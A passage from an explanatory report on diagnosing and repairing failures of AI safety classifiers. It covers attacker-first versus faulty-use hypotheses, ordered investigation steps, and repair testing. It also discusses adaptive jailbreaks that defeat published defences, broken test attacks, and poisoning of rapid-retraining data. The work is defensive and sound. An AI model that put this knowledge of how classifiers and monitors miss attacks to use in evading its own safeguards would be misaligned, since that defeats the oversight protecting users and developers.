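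Containment also changes the system under investigation. If an engineer restores last week's version without saving the current one, the team may never learn which setting was wrong. Engineers should save the logs, settings and version numbers before changing anything, unless waiting even a few minutes would be dangerous.

### The case for suspecting an attacker first

Security teams often have good reason to investigate before they fix anything. According to Google's guidance on security incidents, an attacker, unlike a faulty system, may be watching the responders and may work against them. If the attacker notices a repair, they may go quiet, which hides how far they got, or do as much damage as they can before leaving. Google therefore lists locking accounts and taking systems offline too early among common mistakes. It makes an exception for an imminent and clearly identifiable risk,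 which may justify shutting down a system even though the attacker will notice.

On this view, an investigator who finds a harmful answer should assume that someone caused it on purpose, because wasting a few days on a false suspicion is better than giving a real attacker more time to find other weaknesses.

This argument is much stronger for a break-in than for a safeguard failure. Someone who has broken into a company's network may be able to read its emails and watch the response. A person who gets past a safety classifier usually has only an ordinary account and sees only the answers to their own requests. They can't tell that an investigator is counting classifier decisions or replaying a request on a closed copy. The early checks therefore reveal little to an attacker, and in the example the first two take only three hours together. Google's own teams also begin by sorting reports into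 errors, easily corrected problems and complex attacks, rather than treating every report as an attack.

The ordering rule can still be used if undetected attackers do more harm than other causes. If harm continues until the team finds the cause, the investigator can multiply each cause's probability by the harm that cause does per hour, then divide by the time its check takes. The same proof applies. In the original example, the search for an attacker comes first only if an hour of undetected evasion does more than 50 times as much harm as an hour of an open coverage gap. This could be true if a capable person were seeking help with a weapon and nobody had noticed the gap, but it usually won't be, because anyone can use a gap, including that person.

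A team with enough staff can run the checks in parallel, with one person looking through the user's history and another checking the routes and settings. This takes more hours of work but loses less time if there is an attacker. It is a sensible approach for the most dangerous requests, especially on strongly protected routes.

### How doctors and farmers rule out faulty use

Doctors face a similar question when a patient's blood pressure stays high despite three drugs. The patient may have resistant hypertension, which the drugs fail to control, but the measurement may also be wrong or the patient may not be taking the drugs. *Investigation and management of resistant hypertension* (Faconti, George and colleagues, 2024) gives the British and Irish Hypertension Society's recommended approach.

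A clinician first checks that the measurement is accurate, since a cuff that is too small can give a falsely high reading. The patient then takes readings at home for seven days, because some people's blood pressure is raised only in the clinic, and a 24-hour monitor confirms any high result. The clinician also checks whether the patient is taking the drugs. Studies that tested blood or urine consistently found that around half of people with apparently resistant hypertension were not taking their drugs as prescribed. The society uses the diagnosis only after clinicians have ruled out these explanations and other conditions that raise blood pressure.

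American practice is similar. A 2025 guideline from the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and other bodies replaced the one from 2017. According to Decera Clinical, which teaches health professionals, clinicians must rule out false resistance first by measuring blood pressure accurately, checking whether patients take their drugs and taking readings outside the clinic.

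The share of apparent cases of resistant hypertension that turn out to be false varies widely. In *Identifying pseudo-resistant hypertension and optimizing diuretic therapy for confirmed resistant cases*, Champigny and Nagge (2024) reviewed 41 patients referred to a Canadian clinic with apparent resistance. Careful measurement alone showed that 24 (59%) did not have it, though with so few patients the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 72%. The review *Resistant Hypertension* cites a 2019 analysis of 91 studies, in which 14.7% of treated patients had apparent resistance and 10.3% still did after researchers excluded other explanations, so about 30% of the apparent cases were false.

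Farmers meet the same problem when weeds survive a herbicide. The weeds may have evolved resistance, or they may never have received a lethal dose. SDSU Extension, South Dakota State University's advisory service, tells farmers to rule out a wrong dose, a faulty sprayer and bad weather first. A flowchart from the Government of Saskatchewan sets out the order:

1. If the farmer applied the herbicide at the wrong rate or time, or with poor coverage, the probable cause is an application error.
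2. If the application was correct but there was drought, frost or rain, the weather probably made the herbicide less effective.
3. If neither explains the failure and the farmer has used the same group of herbicides for several years in a row, resistance is a strong suspicion, and the next step is to collect seeds for a laboratory test.

Take Action's *Field Identification and Control of Suspected Herbicide-Resistant Weeds* (2026), a factsheet for American farmers, states that nine out of ten herbicide failures have causes other than resistance, but gives no source. Kansas State University's *Identifying Herbicide Resistance in the Field* repeats the figure and lists an earlier version of the factsheet among its references, so the two are probably not independent evidence.

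Resistance is far more common in laboratory results. According to OMAFRA's *2026 mid season weed survey results* (2026), from Ontario's agriculture ministry, 92 of the 106 weed populations people sent in for resistance testing that season (87%) were resistant. People presumably send in weeds they already suspect are resistant, so this doesn't contradict the factsheet. If resistance explained one in ten failures in the same fields, this selection would have raised the odds of resistance about 60-fold. The starting probabilities for an AI safeguard also depend on how incidents reach the investigator. A team that sees an incident only after other engineers have checked the routes and settings should give adaptive evasion a much higher starting probability than the engineers who saw it first.

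Ontario's two kinds of test also illustrate the choice between a quick check and a conclusive one. The ministry's *Weed Resistance Testing in Ontario* explains that molecular tests can miss resistance. Growing plants from the seeds and spraying them gives no false negatives, but it takes several months.

In both fields, people check for faulty use first, as the rule recommends, because those checks take little effort and often find the cause. An important difference with AI safeguards is that an attacker can search a product for a route without a classifier. A weed can't look for the corner of the field that the sprayer missed, and a patient's blood pressure doesn't itself rise because a doctor chose the wrong cuff size. Finding an application error is therefore a fairly good reason to stop suspecting resistance in weeds, but someone who used a coverage gap may still have been an attacker.

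The time scales also differ. Resistance in weeds usually builds up over years of spraying, but a person can change a request within seconds of being blocked. A doctor can often wait a week for home readings, while a safety team may have only hours to stop further harm. The percentages from medicine and farming don't apply to AI safeguards either.

### A sequence of checks

The sequence below suits a team that initially knows little about the incident. The first three steps keep their place regardless of the probabilities, because they protect the evidence, limit the harm and establish that there is a failure to explain. The remaining steps are ordered by the rule, assuming they take about as much effort as those in the example. Strong signs of adaptation are a reason to start the last step earlier, after the trace or alongside it.

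| Step | What the team does | Result that ends the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the evidence | Copy the request, the answer, the logs, the running settings and the version numbers | The copies are safe from routine deletion and from later changes |
| 2. Contain the harm | Close the affected route or feature, or restrict it | Harmful answers have stopped, or a named person has accepted the risk of waiting |
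| 3. Read the answer and the scope | Have an expert read the full answer, and compare the request with the policy in force that day | If the answer is harmless or the request is outside the scope, the safeguard did not fail and the search ends; otherwise, go to step 4 |
| 4. Trace the request | Follow it through every layer, and compare requests with classifier decisions on each route | A required layer that never ran indicates a coverage gap or a wrong exemption; a correct verdict that the system ignored indicates a defect or a disabled block; if every layer ran and allowed the request, go to step 5 |
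| 5. Replay the request | Run it several times on the live system, the tested version and the classifier alone | If only the live system misses it, compare settings until one change restores the block; if only the classifier alone catches it, examine the joining code and the first-stage classifier; if all three miss it, go to step 6 |
| 6. Test plain versions | Write several new plain versions of the request, and a harmless request in the original form | If the classifier also misses the plain versions, the cause is an ordinary miss; if it catches them, the form hid the harm, so go to step 7 |
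| 7. Look for adaptation | Search this account and others for earlier attempts, and look for the method in public | Changes that follow the safeguard's blocks indicate adaptive evasion; if a reasonable search finds none, treat the case as an ordinary miss and record that the team found no evidence of adaptation |

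## Confirming the cause by repairing it

If the diagnosis is correct, repairing the cause and changing nothing else should stop the failure. If the failure continues, the diagnosis or the repair is wrong.

A repair must be specific to confirm the cause. Suppose a request got through because faulty code cut off its last paragraph. Lowering the threshold might still block it, because the remaining text may score just high enough, and the team would wrongly conclude that the threshold was the cause. Similarly, restarting every server can reload old settings and clear a stalled process at the same time, so the failure may disappear without anyone learning why.

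### Running the test

Engineers first reproduce the failure in a closed copy of the live system. They then make one change and replay the original requests. If the copy now blocks the requests, the engineers undo the change to see whether the failure returns. If it does, that is much stronger evidence that the change fixed the failure than the disappearance alone, which could be a coincidence, such as an outage ending at the same time.

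The original requests are only the start. Suppose a matched test has shown that an invented classifier misses harmful requests inside long documents, and engineers have retrained it on such documents. They run four sets of requests through the old and new versions:

| Requests | Old version | New version | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original harmful requests | 12 of 12 get through | 0 of 12 get through | The diagnosis is wrong, or the repair doesn't work |
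| Fresh harmful requests in long documents | 195 of 300 get through | 0 of 300 get through | The repair is too narrow |
| Other kinds of misuse | 15 of 300 get through | 14 of 300 get through | The repair weakened the safeguard elsewhere |
| Harmless traffic | 10 of 10,000 blocked | 30 of 10,000 blocked | The repair costs too much in false positives |

Here the repair worked, but it tripled the false positives.

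A successful repair may still leave some misses. If the cause was a wrong setting, correcting it should return the safeguard to the detection rate it had in the developer's tests. If that rate was 95%, about 15 of 300 fresh requests that it should catch will still get through, and only a much larger number would suggest another fault.

The team then repeats the test on the live product, since the closed copy may differ from it. UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards for GPT-5.5, so this kind of confirmation was missing.

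### When the repair blocks only the original requests

If the new version blocks the original requests but misses most of the fresh ones, the classifier has probably memorised the examples. A simpler possibility is that someone put the original requests on a block list while containing the incident. The diagnosis may still be right, and engineers can check it by rerunning the matched test on the fresh requests that got through. If the classifier catches those requests when they are reworded plainly, their form is still hiding the harm and the repair was too narrow. If it misses the plain versions too, the investigator mistook a problem with the subject for a problem with the form.

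A repair can also be too broad. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors. It uses prompts that small open models had answered harmfully, 50 for each model. For each prompt, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts that resembled it. Five of the harmless prompts kept the original's structure, and five reused its alarming words.

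The researchers then tried four repair methods that adjust a model's internal numbers while it runs, without retraining it. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 3 4B. The last column is the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Repair method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
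| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |

AST and AdaSteer refused nearly the same share of harmful prompts, but AST also refused more than 70% of the harmless prompts that resembled them. CAST barely changed the MMLU score but refused many more of these harmless prompts, and AlphaSteer did the reverse. A team therefore needs to test the repair on both general traffic and harmless requests that resemble the incident.

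As the first row shows, the unrepaired model already refused 18.2% of the harmful prompts, even though each set was derived from a prompt it had answered. Another model refused 40.1%. A team that didn't test the old version would credit the repair with those refusals. The exact percentages are weak evidence about deployed classifiers, because Canesse and colleagues tested a different kind of repair.

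### Separating two causes

When a failure has two causes, the team can repair each one alone and then both together. The invented trace in the section on finding the layer had two faults. The input classifier received only part of the request, and the system ignored the output classifier's verdict. Suppose engineers replay 200 harmful requests that got through while both faults were present:

| Requests that still get through, out of 200 | Output verdicts ignored | Output verdicts obeyed |
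|---|---|---|
| Input text cut off | 200 | 24 |
| Input text complete | 60 | 8 |

Repairing the input alone stops 140 requests, and repairing the output alone stops 176. These add up to 316, but repairing both stops only 192, because either repair alone would stop the same 124 requests. Only the input repair stops another 16, only the output repair stops another 52, and 8 get through even with both repairs.

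The 124 requests can't usefully be attributed to one fault, because either classifier would have blocked them if it had been working. If a report needs one number for each fault, the team can average the number of requests each repair stops when made first and when made second. The input repair stops 140 requests if made first and 16 if made second, an average of 78. The average for the output repair is 114, and the two averages add up to 192.

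Two faults in the same classifier produce the opposite pattern. If the classifier receives cut-off text and the system also doesn't act on its verdict, passing it the complete text changes nothing. Acting on the verdict may not help much either, because the harmful part is still missing from the classifier's input. A team that tries one repair, sees no improvement and undoes it before trying the other could wrongly rule out both faults. Only testing both repairs together would show that they matter.

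### What zero failures in 300 trials shows

In the long-document example, none of the 300 fresh requests got through. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each request gets through with probability *p*, the chance that none of 300 does is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

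If the repaired safeguard has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A single failure in those 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

Passing the test after the repair is weak evidence that the repair worked unless the old version failed often. If the old version let through only 0.5% of requests of this kind, it would have passed the same test about 22% of the time.

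The trials also have to be independent and drawn at random from the kind of request the team cares about. Rewording one request 300 times does not produce independent trials. If engineers keep adjusting the repair until it passes the same 300 requests, they have fitted it to those requests and need new ones to test it.

The bound doesn't hold for an attacker who can change the requests. Suppose one wording in a thousand defeats the repaired classifier. Testers who try 300 random wordings have about a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who finds one can reuse it and may succeed almost every time, even though only 0.1% of random wordings work. Attackers can also invent a kind of request that the testers' sample could not have included. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks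 succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

After repairing a safeguard against adaptive evasion, the team needs skilled testers to attack the new version and change their approach when it blocks them. If the testers find no way through, the team can honestly report only the effort made, such as "five testers found nothing in 200 hours", not a failure rate.

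### When the test attack is broken

A safeguard can also look repaired because the test attack has stopped working for some other reason. Suppose a jailbreak worked in 40 of 50 tries last week and works in 1 of 50 on the repaired system today. If it also works in only 2 of 50 tries on an unrepaired copy, the test doesn't show whether the repair worked. The test script may be cutting off the end of the request or counting network errors as blocks.

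Researchers have met this problem for years with adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Attack programs often find these alterations by following the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input affect the classifier's output. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference, seven of which relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Images that fooled the classifiers still existed, and Athalye and his colleagues developed other ways to find them.

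A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect, and they set out good practice for testing defences. This guidance didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen more peer-reviewed defences and found that the original tests had overestimated their robustness too.

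Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed automatic warnings for six ways an attack can fail. They re-tested seven published defences on 100 images each. One classifier had appeared to label 95% of images correctly under attack, but only because numerical errors had disabled the attack. Once the attack was fixed, its accuracy was 1%. Another classifier's accuracy fell from 48% to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 10.

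Some of the faults were ordinary bugs. Several widely used attack programs returned the last image they had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. A test of a chat assistant would have the same bug if it graded only the last reply in each conversation and missed an earlier harmful one.

One of the warnings is that an attack must be faulty if it fails even when allowed to alter an image without limit. Such an attack could simply turn the image into a picture of something else. The equivalent test for a jailbreak is to run it with blocking switched off. OpenAI's CyberGym replay for GPT-5.6 included this control. The attack worked well without blocking, so the later 0% success rate was unlikely to come from a broken attack.

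Odd patterns in the results can also expose a broken attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that in the original tests of a defence called Sabre, an attack with 100 steps did worse than an attack with one. Fixing one line of code was enough to break the defence. Another strong sign, described in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that attackers who can't see inside the classifier succeed where attackers with full access fail. If outsiders with ordinary accounts get past a repaired safeguard that the developer's own testers can't beat, the developer should look for a fault in its testers' attack.

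Passing these checks doesn't establish that a safeguard is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised researchers for treating five common warning signs as a conclusive test. Pintor and colleagues warn against treating their own six the same way.

### Repairing a classifier from a few examples

When the cause is a weakness in the classifier, the team may have only a few examples to train on. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that is enough to repair the classifier. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods. A language model tried to write 1,000 similar requests per method, covering other kinds of harm, and the researchers retrained a classifier on the results.

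The success rate of new attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 for those using the same methods, and by a factor of more than 15 for those using altered versions. When the researchers trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both groups, compared with about 1.3% when they used the generated requests.

They also tried having a language model write text patterns to filter out the attacks. These filters worked well on the original methods but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions, so a team that tested only the original methods would have overrated them.

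Anthropic used the same approach in its May 2025 test, in which retraining cut attack success to about a twentieth. Splitting the attacks by date made this a better test than a random split, which could have put near-copies of the same attack in both halves. But people had written all the attacks before the retrained classifier existed, so none could have been designed to evade it. The altered methods in *Rapid Response* were also fixed in advance. Both results are good evidence that retraining generalises beyond the examples, but much weaker evidence that it would stop the same attackers for long.

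*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has largely automated the repair of its deployed safety classifier. Staff confirm a new type of failure and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and the system drops some of those the classifier already handles well, then retrains it. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system repaired 14 of 15 weaknesses. It failed on an attack in a less widely used language, in which the models that write the training examples are weak.

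Sangfor's system releases a new version only if it passes two checks. Both use F1, a score out of 100 that combines the detection rate with the share of blocked requests that were harmful. The new version must score at least 95 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat must be no more than 5 points below the previous version's. Small losses could therefore add up over several repairs. This didn't happen with the first threat in the study, where F1 was 96.65 after the repair for that threat and 96.24 five repairs later.

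The results for two of the threats show that a repair can also reduce false positives:

| Threat | Harmful requests caught, before and after | Harmless requests blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6%, then 98.9% | 17.8%, then 1.5% |
| Requests framed as role-play | 97.4%, then 97.7% | 66.9%, then 1.7% |

The old classifier blocked two thirds of the harmless role-play requests, so it handled role-play less well than it seemed to. The improvement probably came from including harmless requests in the same form or on the same subject, which made up about half of the generated examples.

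Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the figures are the company's own, though it has published its test sets. The false positive rates in the table cover only requests related to the two threats, so they don't show how many ordinary customer requests the new version blocks. The system also handles only single requests and exchanges, so it doesn't cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

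Retraining a classifier quickly on reported attacks creates a new weakness. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that tampered examples can make the retrained classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Ming and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to keep a person in charge of confirming each new threat.

### The cost in false positives and delay

A small rise in the false positive rate can affect many people. In the long-document example, the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, which would block another 20,000 requests a day on a product that receives 10 million harmless ones. Anthropic believes it could offset the extra false positives on biology questions by training on more harmless advanced biology, which fits Sangfor's experience. But Anthropic accepted extra false positives in coding when it repaired Fable 5's classifier.

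Attackers can keep using a weakness while its repair is delayed. Anthropic expects that adjusting its classifiers will often take 1 to 10 days, while fixing a fundamental weakness exposed by an attack may take weeks or months. It predicted that effective universal jailbreaks would be public for no more than about one day in every five to ten. For that prediction to hold, such jailbreaks could appear no more than once every 15 to 30 days if each repair took three days, or once every 50 to 100 days if each took ten.

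Anthropic's retraining times suggest that most of the delay may come from deploying a new classifier rather than from making and testing it. Skipping the test on harmless traffic would therefore save little time.

Peng and colleagues point out that fast repair works best when each failure does little harm, because the developer then has time to respond. If a single answer can cause serious harm, even a repair that takes an hour may come too late.
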